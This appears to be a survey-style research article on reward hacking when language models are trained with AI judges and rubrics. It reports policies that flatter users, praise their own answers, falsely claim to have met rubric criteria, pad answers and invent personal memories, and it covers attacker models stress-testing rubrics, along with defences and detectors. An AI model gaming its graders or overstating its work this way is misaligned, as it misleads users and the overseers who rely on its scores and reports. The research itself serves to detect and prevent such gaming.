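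Raters with similar overall rates can still disagree about individual answers. The preference models' verdicts on flattery conflicted with the human majority in 40.6% of pairs. Picking at random would have produced conflicts in 50%, so the models were not much better than chance at predicting which flattering answers people would like. The human standard was itself uncertain, since only about 22% of the human verdicts on sycophancy were unanimous after the researchers excluded ties and three-way splits.

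### Lists, and small imbalances in the data

The preference models chose the version with list formatting in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists about as much, and the two disagreed in only 12.6% of pairs. Preference models can still be gamed when they match human taste this closely. If lists score a little higher on most prompts, training makes them more frequent everywhere, including on prompts where continuous prose would explain the point better. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that many preference models favor lists, emojis and other stylistic markers, and that alignment training easily amplifies these preferences.

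To find out where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the preference models' training data. When only one of the two answers was a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the verdict was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong preference model. These figures suggest that the models had turned mild imbalances in the data into stronger preferences, much as Singhal and colleagues found for length. The evidence is correlational, though, because nobody retrained the models on data without the imbalances.

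### Retraining preference models on flawed rewrites

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the preference models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds artificial examples to the training data. They took comparisons in which neither answer showed a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer. In the new comparison, the original winner is still labeled the better answer. They fine-tuned the preference models on 500 to 1,000 such examples for each feature, sometimes with ordinary comparisons mixed in.

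The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often the models chose the version with the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |

The average score on RewardBench barely changed. With about 100 pairs per feature, only the drops in disagreement about vagueness and jargon were clearly larger than chance. Disagreement about lists and sycophancy may have risen because the models had not been overrating these features, so penalizing them moved the models away from human preferences.

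Matching human preferences is a questionable goal when it comes to flattery. A preference model that chose flattering answers as often as people do would agree with people more, but it would still teach the policy to flatter. A model that chose them less often than people do might be better, although this would count as an error under the agreement measure.

Another limitation is that the altered answer had already lost its comparison, so a preference model can rank the new pair correctly by recognising the weaker answer, without learning anything about the added feature. Pairs that differ only in that feature would force the model to learn about it. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy against the corrected models, so their experiment does not show whether a policy would flatter less or exploit a trait they had not measured.

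### Flattering the user and praising the answer

Flattery and self-praise exploit different errors by the judge. When a policy flatters the user, the judge may read the answer correctly but wrongly treat agreeableness as a merit. When a policy praises its own answer, for example by stating that it is complete and accurate, the error is accepting that statement as evidence. Requiring the judge to quote the passage that satisfies each criterion can expose an empty claim of completeness, but it does little against flattery, because the compliment is in the text and the question is whether it deserves credit.

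Training can also produce flattery without an AI judge. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Those ratings came from the people the model was flattering, whereas the raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment read answers to somebody else's question and were split about evenly. An AI judge has no feelings to flatter, so its preference for flattering answers has to come from its training. Replacing user ratings with an AI judge would therefore remove one source of flattery but would not necessarily reduce it overall.

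### Kimi K2's rules for judging itself

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, wrote rules against both habits into the training of its language model Kimi K2. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) says the model judges its own work on tasks without checkable answers, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. K2 writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs using a set of rubrics. The comparisons rank the answers and determine the reward. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained K2 on a mix of open-source and in-house preference data to make it a competent judge. During reinforcement learning, the company kept updating the critic with results from tasks that a program or answer key can check.

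Three core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, conversational engagement, and an objective manner. The last marks an answer down for excessive praise of users or their questions, and for remarks about the conversation itself. Two further rules, aimed directly at reward hacking, forbid opening with a compliment to the user or the question and forbid any sentence that explains why the answer is good or how it fulfilled the request. K2 can weigh even mandatory rubrics against its own judgment, so breaking these rules does not automatically disqualify an answer.

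The report warns that this scheme may favour answers that appear confident, even where the question is ambiguous or subjective, because the rules against self-assessment also discourage disclaimers and hedges, such as an admission that the answer may be wrong. The clarity rubric also rewards a single decisive answer when a user asks for a recommendation, which can discourage cautious answers or ones that set out several views. As a result, K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty. Moonshot does not measure how often this happens, and suggests that later versions could treat well-founded uncertainty more carefully.

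The wording of the second rule suggests how the side effect could arise. The rule bans only sentences explaining why the answer is good, yet the report describes the rules as prohibiting expressions of doubt too. Both praise and doubt are comments by the policy on its own answer, so a judge that learns to mark down such comments in general will discourage both. But honest caveats, unlike self-praise, help the reader decide how far to trust the answer. A rule against one form of gaming can therefore make the policy lose a useful habit, just as the length penalty tested by Lamparth and colleagues left a policy overconfident.

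An ideal judge would reward confidence when the answer is right and doubt when it is likely to be wrong. To do that, the judge has to know which answers are right, but the self-critique was designed for tasks where nobody can readily check. On such tasks, the judge may only be able to tell which answer sounds more confident. Vague answers can benefit from the same weakness, because a general statement is hard to refute even when the policy asserts it firmly.

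### Claims of having met the rubric

Moonshot used a separate check on tasks that test whether a model follows detailed instructions. A program verified requirements such as length, a judge assessed those that needed interpretation, and another step looked for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues that found the same behaviour, in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers that fooled the judge marking the rubric.

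Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, measured how much these claims can add to a score while comparing two ways of preparing a small policy for reinforcement learning on rubrics. In the first, the policy learned to imitate the answers of a larger teacher model, which was given the rubric for each question and told to maximize the score without mentioning the rubric. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that the teacher, again given the rubric, assigned to each possible next word. Both policies then went through GRPO, with the open model Qwen3-32B as training judge. The judge received the whole rubric and returned only true or false for each criterion.

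On a set of science questions, the policy that had begun with imitation increasingly described its own answers as correct, well structured and long enough. One question asked for the derivation of a probability distribution in physics. In an excerpt from its answer, this policy describes a derivation and says that the answer contains it. The judge gave the answer full marks. The other policy gave actual formulas and scored 0.648.

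At step 600 of reinforcement learning, Wang, Shi and colleagues searched each policy's answers for such claims by matching words and phrases. They had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, telling it to give no credit for the claims alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. The scores in the table are averages over all the answers, including those they did not regrade.

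| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Answers flagged | Original score | Regraded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

For the first policy, regrading removed more than half of the score. Since it applied to only three quarters of the answers, each flagged answer lost about 0.57 points on average. Most of the correction came from the new instructions, which alone lowered the average to 0.422. An automatic check of the quotations then removed credit where the quoted text was missing, was only a heading or only asked for an answer, lowering the average to 0.404. The judge could therefore detect most of the empty claims once it was instructed to look for them. Regrading finished answers cannot show whether it would still do so after a policy had trained against the stricter instructions.

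The table gives weaker evidence that the second policy was honest. Regrading could barely lower its average, because it applied to only 1.7% of the answers, and answers with empty claims that the word search missed kept their original scores. A test on held-out questions avoids this problem, because a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded every answer and was told to discount unsupported claims. The policy prepared by distillation still scored higher, but by less, with 0.735 against 0.682 at 3 billion parameters and 0.829 against 0.815 at 7 billion. The fall from 0.830 to 0.404 may therefore be specific to one training run and one judge.

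Inflated scores also remove information that training needs. At step 600, all eight answers received full rubric credit in 41.2% of the first policy's prompt groups. In these groups the rubric gives GRPO no basis for ranking the answers, so a complete derivation scores no higher than an answer that merely claims to contain one. Other parts of the reward, such as a penalty for overlong answers, can then determine which answers the update favours.

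Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest why the claims spread in only one of the two policies. The teacher's answers were meant to maximize a rubric score, so they may have contained claims of compliance alongside real content. A policy that learned to imitate them would start reinforcement learning with the habit of making such claims, and the judge's errors would then strengthen it. On-policy distillation does not train the policy to reproduce the teacher's complete answers, which may have kept it from picking up the habit.

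In another version, the teacher received no instruction to maximize the score. The policy then learned a different way to game the judge. It wrote outlines of what an answer should contain, and the judge gave these high scores too. The researchers did not test their explanation by filtering the claims out of the teacher's answers.

### A rubric for detecting gaming

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), at Ant Group and Zhejiang University, built more than 10,000 rubrics and trained a model with 30 billion parameters on writing and conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, they report that the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria early in training, when it was practising only a few skills. Wang, Hao and colleagues list this work among recent systems in which researchers have reported length bias, self-praise, a flattering tone and similar failures.

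Huang and colleagues collected the answers with suspiciously high rewards from these early runs, sorted them into recurring types of gaming, and used these types to write a defence rubric, which they applied in all later stages. Their reward framework includes a veto, so an answer that fails a criterion for detecting gaming can lose its credit on every other criterion. This is stricter than K2's method, in which the critic weighs the rules against its other judgments. When the veto applies, an answer gains nothing from self-praise that raises its scores on other criteria. A false alarm also does more harm, because a good answer can lose all its credit.

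Huang and colleagues report that the defence rubric prevented sudden spikes in reward and let them train for longer, but they give no measured comparison of runs with and without it. A rubric built from observed failures can only describe the tricks that earlier policies found, so it needs updating as the policy changes.

They also used rubrics to change the policy's style deliberately. One rubric, for plain narrative, rewards restraint, concrete sensory detail and a sense of authenticity, and penalizes preachy or formulaic prose. A user asked the trained model when in its life it had felt most alive, and it replied with a first-person memory of a mountain. The answer fits the rubric well, but the memory is invented, and a judge that scores how authentic an answer feels will not necessarily penalize that.

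### When training discovers self-praise

Self-praise usually appears later in training than other exploits. Wang, Hao and colleagues showed this in their controlled environment by training Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks, with a bonus for a different feature in each run. They defined the start of gaming as the first step at which two signals had both passed a threshold: the gap between the total reward and the reward without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers that showed the feature.

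They also measured how the feature related to real success before gaming began, using answers from the first 60 steps. They divided the odds that a successful answer showed the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers, and a ratio below 1 means the opposite.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which gaming began | Instruction-following score after training |
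|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| A particular output format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Praise of its own answer | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| No bonus | — | — | 33.3 |

The last column comes from a separate benchmark, on which the model scored 31.7 before training. Self-praise took the longest to emerge and led to the lowest score. In the early steps it appeared mostly in answers that failed the task, so training for the task probably discouraged it. The policy had to produce self-praise often enough by chance for the bonus to outweigh this pressure. Three runs are too few to establish a general rule, but Wang, Hao and colleagues report the same pattern in all six runs where gaming appeared, including those on medical questions.

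Self-praise appeared late even though Qwen3-4B could easily write it. When asked directly, the model produced self-praise in 95% of 300 attempts, compared with 66% for the required output format. Once gaming had begun, self-praise increased quickly, while the format spread more slowly, probably because the model often failed to produce it. A developer who watches only the first few hundred steps could therefore conclude that a judge is safe from self-praise just before the policy starts using it.

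A reward bonus for phrases that wish the user well led to gaming on medical questions but had no effect on instruction-following tasks within the training period, although the model could write such phrases almost every time on request. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that these phrases were too rare in answers to instruction-following tasks for the policy to discover the bonus in time.

On the medical questions, the model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 before training to 47.4 after training without a bonus. It rose to only 43.2 with a bonus for good wishes, and fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. Because the experiment rewarded self-praise by design, it shows how a policy responds when a judge makes that error, but not how common the error is in ordinary judges.

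A general benchmark with an AI judge did not always reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained on instruction following with a self-praise bonus scored 10.5, while the policy trained without the bonus scored 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also rewarded the habits the first policy had learned, which would make that judge a poor check on this kind of gaming.

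## Meeting a rubric without giving a better answer

A rubric replaces one overall score with a list of specific checks, which should make flattery and a confident tone less effective. A policy can still gain reward without writing better answers, in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, or the answer may meet every criterion and still be poor because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two problems separately.

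### One weak judge, one strong judge and a panel

Written as a formula, the rubric reward is

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of faults avoided) ÷ total weight

Suppose a rubric gives 3 of its 10 points for saying when to see a doctor. If the judge awards those points for a vague remark about seeking help, the reward rises by 0.3, and training reinforces the remark as strongly as it would the advice the rubric asked for.

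Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, using GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. They used 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric from RubricHub, a public collection of machine-written rubrics. They trained on each subject twice, changing only the training judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a reference panel on 83% of medical and 76% of science verdicts. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects but costs much more to run.

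A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, and credited a criterion only if all three models did. The scoring formula was also the same, so any gap between the training reward and the panel's score had to come from the judges.

### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered a fixed set of 300 test prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues call a criterion newly credited if the training judge marked it as met at this checkpoint but not at the one before. They then define

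exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 10 points and all three panel members reject criteria worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40%. The measure is deliberately conservative, since a criterion that only two members reject does not count.

| | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
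|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's rate was already high at the first checkpoint, before training had changed the policy much, so the starting level mostly reflects how carelessly the judge marks. The increase is better evidence of gaming. By the end of the medical run, the panel found that about two thirds of what the policy had newly gained credit for was not in its answers. Under the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's score rose together, although the panel still rejected a substantial share of the new credits.

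As an outside check, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the two medical runs on 1,000 HealthBench questions, with GPT-4.1 grading the answers. The untrained policy scored 21.4%. Training with the weak judge raised the score to 29.3% at step 200, but it slipped to 27.7% by step 450. Training with the strong judge raised it to 31.9% at step 350, and it stayed close to that. When trained with the weak judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters got higher panel scores than the 7-billion-parameter policy, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so they cannot say how much the results would vary between runs.

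### How judges give unearned credit

In 53,447 cases across the four runs, the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the training judge had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types.

| Type of error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion required at least three items, each explained. The judge accepted an answer that only mentioned several. |
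| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | The criterion required a recommendation and the reason for it. The judge found the recommendation and supplied the reason itself. |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The judge accepted a related concept in place of the one that the criterion named. |

The marking instructions already required the judge to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet, with an exception for lists of optional examples. Giving partial credit was still the most common error.

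The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were almost the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors come from the general difficulty of marking rubrics and not from one model's weaknesses. The evidence is limited, because both training judges are OpenAI models and a single model described every failure.

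### A diagnostic that needs no panel

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measurement that uses only the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric in view:

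gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages were −1.0 and −0.7, for example, the gap would be −0.3. A gap close to zero means that the policy tends to write the same kind of answer whether or not it can see the rubric.

The gap is informative because the answers written with the rubric in view score about the same throughout training. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel gave them between 0.75 and 0.83, and never gave the policy's ordinary answers more than 0.38. In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint every time, so under the weak judge it could not be used to decide when to stop.

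Stopping on time had a modest benefit. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel score at all three policy sizes, while stopping at the highest training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The gap measures how close the policy is to answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it cannot reveal a fault in the rubric itself. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even as the policy got worse by another measure.

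### When the rubric leaves out what makes an answer bad

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare answers from the policy trained under the strong medical judge with answers from the untrained policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it judged without them.

| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
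|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The strong judge reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall score fell by 0.95 with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one, though the two evaluations differed slightly. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65. But even in the strong science run, the closest to parity, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

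This finding depends heavily on whether the rubric-free graders are right. Their instructions were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer, which puts the trained policy's style at a disadvantage. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts on individual criteria but not on these overall comparisons. The effect was also smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall score fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

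They trace the disagreement to the kinds of criteria in the rubrics. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts into those an answer meets by including something and those it meets by being correct or leaving something out. The first kind carried 90.2% of the weight and the second 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts, warnings and formatting an answer should have, but can hardly list every way it could be misleading or bloated.

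Over training, the policy's pass rate on content criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its pass rate on correctness and avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor. A policy can add such a disclaimer to almost any medical answer, much as constitutional policies added reassurance.

The extra content also came with more errors. Across 200 prompts at eight points in training, answers that met more content criteria made more factual claims (correlation 0.44) and more false ones (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01), so individual claims were about equally reliable. These correlations don't show that meeting more criteria caused the errors.

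### Planting a known bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to attribute a change in the policy to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues avoid this in their CHERRL environment by adding a bonus for one known feature to an ordinary rubric score. They tested four features on two tasks, and the policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. On the medical questions, the time it took to do so varied widely.

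| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases wishing the user well | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Praise of its own answer | 0.57 | 460 |
| A particular output format | — | no gaming |

As in the instruction-following runs, the policy started gaming features later when they had lower odds ratios, meaning a weaker association with early success. The order was the same with smaller and larger bonuses. The ratio does not predict timing across tasks. Particular words had a higher ratio on instruction following than any feature in this table, yet the policy took longer to exploit them there.

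Once gaming started, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the six runs. The exception was the output format on instruction following, whose share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. A bigger bonus did not make up for the policy's difficulty in producing the format.

Because CHERRL records when gaming begins, it can also test methods of detecting gaming. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing data, and gave it the training log. The log contained the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what the policy is exploiting, measures how often that feature appears, and narrows down when the exploitation began.

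The better version of this agent detected gaming in all six runs, and its estimate of when the gaming began was off by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also detected gaming every time, but its average error ranged from 33 to 70 steps depending on the underlying model. Monitors that examined the answers one step at a time missed the gaming in three of the six runs, and showing them the scores did not help. Gaming of this kind is easier to see as a change over time than in a single answer. The comparison does not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm, because all six runs involved gaming. Each run also had only one planted bias.

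### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that a rubric is easy to exploit because it stays the same. A policy that finds an easy way to satisfy a generic criterion, such as good organisation, is rewarded for it at every step and on every prompt that includes that criterion. Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random share of each rubric's criteria before calculating the reward, keeping at least three, and makes a new selection at each step. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

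The judge has to grade all 16 answers to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, because GRPO compares them with one another. It makes no difference whether the reward is divided by the weight of the remaining criteria or by some other constant, because GRPO's normalization cancels the divisor.

Yang, Guo and colleagues explain the intended effect with a calculation. In their example, the method drops each criterion with probability 0.5, and half of a group's answers meet each criterion. One answer leads its group by meeting a single criterion worth 6 points, and another leads by meeting six criteria worth 1 point each. With the full rubric, both are 3 points above the average. With dropout, both lead by 1.5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the first answer and about 0.6 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for an answer that relies on one criterion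 than for one that is better in many ways, which should slow the spread of narrow tricks. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it is the mechanism.

They kept GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge, and tested the policies on research questions (ResearchQA) and health questions (HealthBench-Hard). The table shows the reference scores of the 8-billion-parameter policy.

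| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Peak scores are nearly the same with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slows the decline that follows. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. A developer who trained without dropout and stopped at the peak would have done better than one who used dropout and trained to step 600. But finding the peak requires a reference judge or a diagnostic such as the self-internalization gap, and dropout requires neither.

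Gains at other sizes ranged from zero to 5.3 points. In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter policy did best when half the criteria were dropped. Dropping 60% gave slightly worse results than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer. Another method, which gave extra weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most, averaged 27.0%, worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Yang, Guo and colleagues suspect that the criteria given extra weight are often the ones the policy is learning to game.

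Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, at least one remains 87.5% of the time and still rewards the same behaviour. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit. This raised the reference score further in both subjects and at every size.

The reference judge also marked answers against rubrics, so the results show that dropout reduced unearned credit, but not whether it helped with faults the rubrics don't cover.

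### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried to make rubrics catch more faults by adding criteria against them and by giving more weight to the existing ones. Neither did much in their tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and medical rubrics from RubricHub. They concluded that a rubric reward measures coverage, the share of the desired content that an answer includes, but not precision, the share of the answer that is worth including.

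Their method, FORK, calculates precision sentence by sentence. The judge matches the sentences in an answer to the criteria they help to meet. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which its matching sentences share equally, so four sentences that repeat the same point get a quarter each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for that answer. The judge also decides whether each sentence is factually correct. Precision is the proportion of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and the reward combines it with coverage:

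reward = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage ÷ (β² × precision + coverage)

With β = 1, an answer with coverage of 0.8 and precision of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.32, while one with 0.6 on both gets 0.6. An ordinary rubric reward would be higher for the first answer. Values of β above 1 give coverage more weight.

GPT-5.4 graded the trained policies on medical test prompts. The win rate comes from comparing these policies with the untrained one, without a rubric, using the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues.

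| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 22.6% | 46.6% | — | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, plus general criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage, with more weight on criteria against faults | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
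| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

A method that adds criteria during training won 10.6%. The general criteria probably failed because they made up only a small part of each rubric, so the policy could get a higher reward by adding content without meeting them. In FORK, low precision reduces the whole reward.

Asking the judge which of two answers it preferred, with necessity and correctness among its instructions, worked almost as well as FORK by win rate, but FORK had a clearer advantage in coverage. FORK's advantage over an ordinary rubric reward carried over to HealthBench, where it won 74.1% of comparisons against 7.1% for coverage alone. In science, a version with β = 1.25 won 67.1% on ResearchQA against 16.1%, though its coverage was lower (58.9% against 64.4%).

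The win rates are less reliable than they look because they depend on how the graders' instructions are worded. FORK rewards brevity and accuracy, and the original instructions told graders to value both. When Ryu and colleagues repeated the comparison with differently worded instructions, FORK's win rate on the medical prompts rose to 84.8%, while that of a variant with answers almost twice as long rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. The wording can thus decide whether graders prefer a long answer to the untrained policy's short one, which also weakens the rubric-free result from Scale AI.

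FORK gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. On a small sample, the training judge's verdicts on necessity had a correlation of only 0.53 with those of three frontier models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. Sharing credit among sentences helps somewhat. When the researchers removed 40% of the sentences from 40 answers, starting with those this method marked as unnecessary, the answers lost almost no coverage. Coverage fell steadily when they instead asked the judge directly which sentences were unnecessary and removed those.

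### Stress-testing machine-written rubrics

Developers usually have a language model write the rubrics, because having experts write one for every prompt is too slow and expensive. Qin, Xie and colleagues tested in *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) whether such rubrics reward dishonest answers. They wrote 169 tasks that ask for a firm conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support, so an honest answer has to say that the evidence is insufficient.

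One task requires a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence includes no prevention trials. One criterion in the rubric, which Claude Sonnet wrote, gave full marks for an answer of 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant no effect. An answer giving that figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining why nobody could calculate the probability scored 36.

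Every rubric goes through the same test. A model writes the rubric from the question and evidence. An attacking model, Claude Opus 5, then reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible. A judge scores that answer and a prepared honest one. A verifier checks the attacking answer against a list of permitted claims, which the evidence allows, and forbidden claims, which it does not. The rubric fails if the attacking answer makes a forbidden claim and still scores at least as high as the honest one.

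On 150 of the tasks, rubrics from eleven models failed between 8% (Claude Opus 5) and 26% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the time. On 45 tasks that Qin and colleagues selected for difficulty, failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%, and seven of the eleven models did worse than a simple rubric that rewarded decisive answers. Rubrics based on the lists of permitted claims never failed on these 45 tasks, but this is less surprising because the verifier used the same lists. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced their failure rates on the difficult tasks, from 36% to 22% in the best case and from 67% to 49% in the worst.

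The absolute failure rates depend heavily on the verifier. When Qin and colleagues kept one set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the verifier, the failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The study trained no policy. Its attacker reads the rubric before writing, whereas a policy in training sees only its rewards, so a failure shows that a high-scoring dishonest answer exists, but not that training would produce one.

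Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use a similar attack to repair rubrics before training begins. An attacking model tries to write an answer that earns full marks despite a serious defect. For example, if a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer says Paris, an answer that also places the city in Asia can earn full marks. If the judge awards full marks and a separate model confirms the defect, a repairing model rewrites the rubric so that the answer loses credit. A reviewing model then checks that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds. It also requires each criterion to check only one thing, which may also reduce partial credit for compound criteria.

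The repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score in 77.1% of pairs, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best rival method. The repairs added few criteria (on one benchmark, the average rose from 4.36 to 4.66), so the improvement came mostly from better wording. When the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, accuracy was 71.7%.

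Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 user queries. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, but the margin varied. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3% for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 22.8% for the best rival. For Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, it rose from 40.0% to 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the best rival. The researchers did not track the training reward against a reference judge, so their evidence that the repairs reduced gaming is indirect. They also acknowledge that a mistake by the model that confirms defects can end up in the repaired rubric.

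## Larger judges and judges that reason

Besides repairing the rubric or reshaping the reward, developers can replace the judge with a larger model or one that writes out its reasoning before scoring. Both usually agree more closely with a strong reference judge on a fixed set of answers. In training, however, the policy adapts to the judge, so this closer agreement may not last.

### A controlled comparison of judges

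Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, ran the most detailed study of this. They used the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained much smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Training them all to the same standard made it easier to compare them fairly.

The reference judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The answers came from Tulu 3, a public collection of prompts paired with answers from many models. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on these scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score immediately. The reasoning judges, which went up to only 8 billion parameters because they cost more to run, learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

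reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference score)² ÷ 81

The largest possible error is 9 points, whose square is 81, so a judge that missed by 3 points still earned 0.89. A reply without a valid score earned −1. This stage helped mainly by cutting malformed replies from 5–10% to under 1%.

Each judge then supplied the reward for three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training used GRPO and ran for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours. At intervals, both the training judge and the reference judge graded the policy's answers to 1,000 prompts it had not trained on.

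### Judges that score without reasoning

The policies gamed every non-reasoning judge. Most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With larger judges, the decline generally started later and from a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

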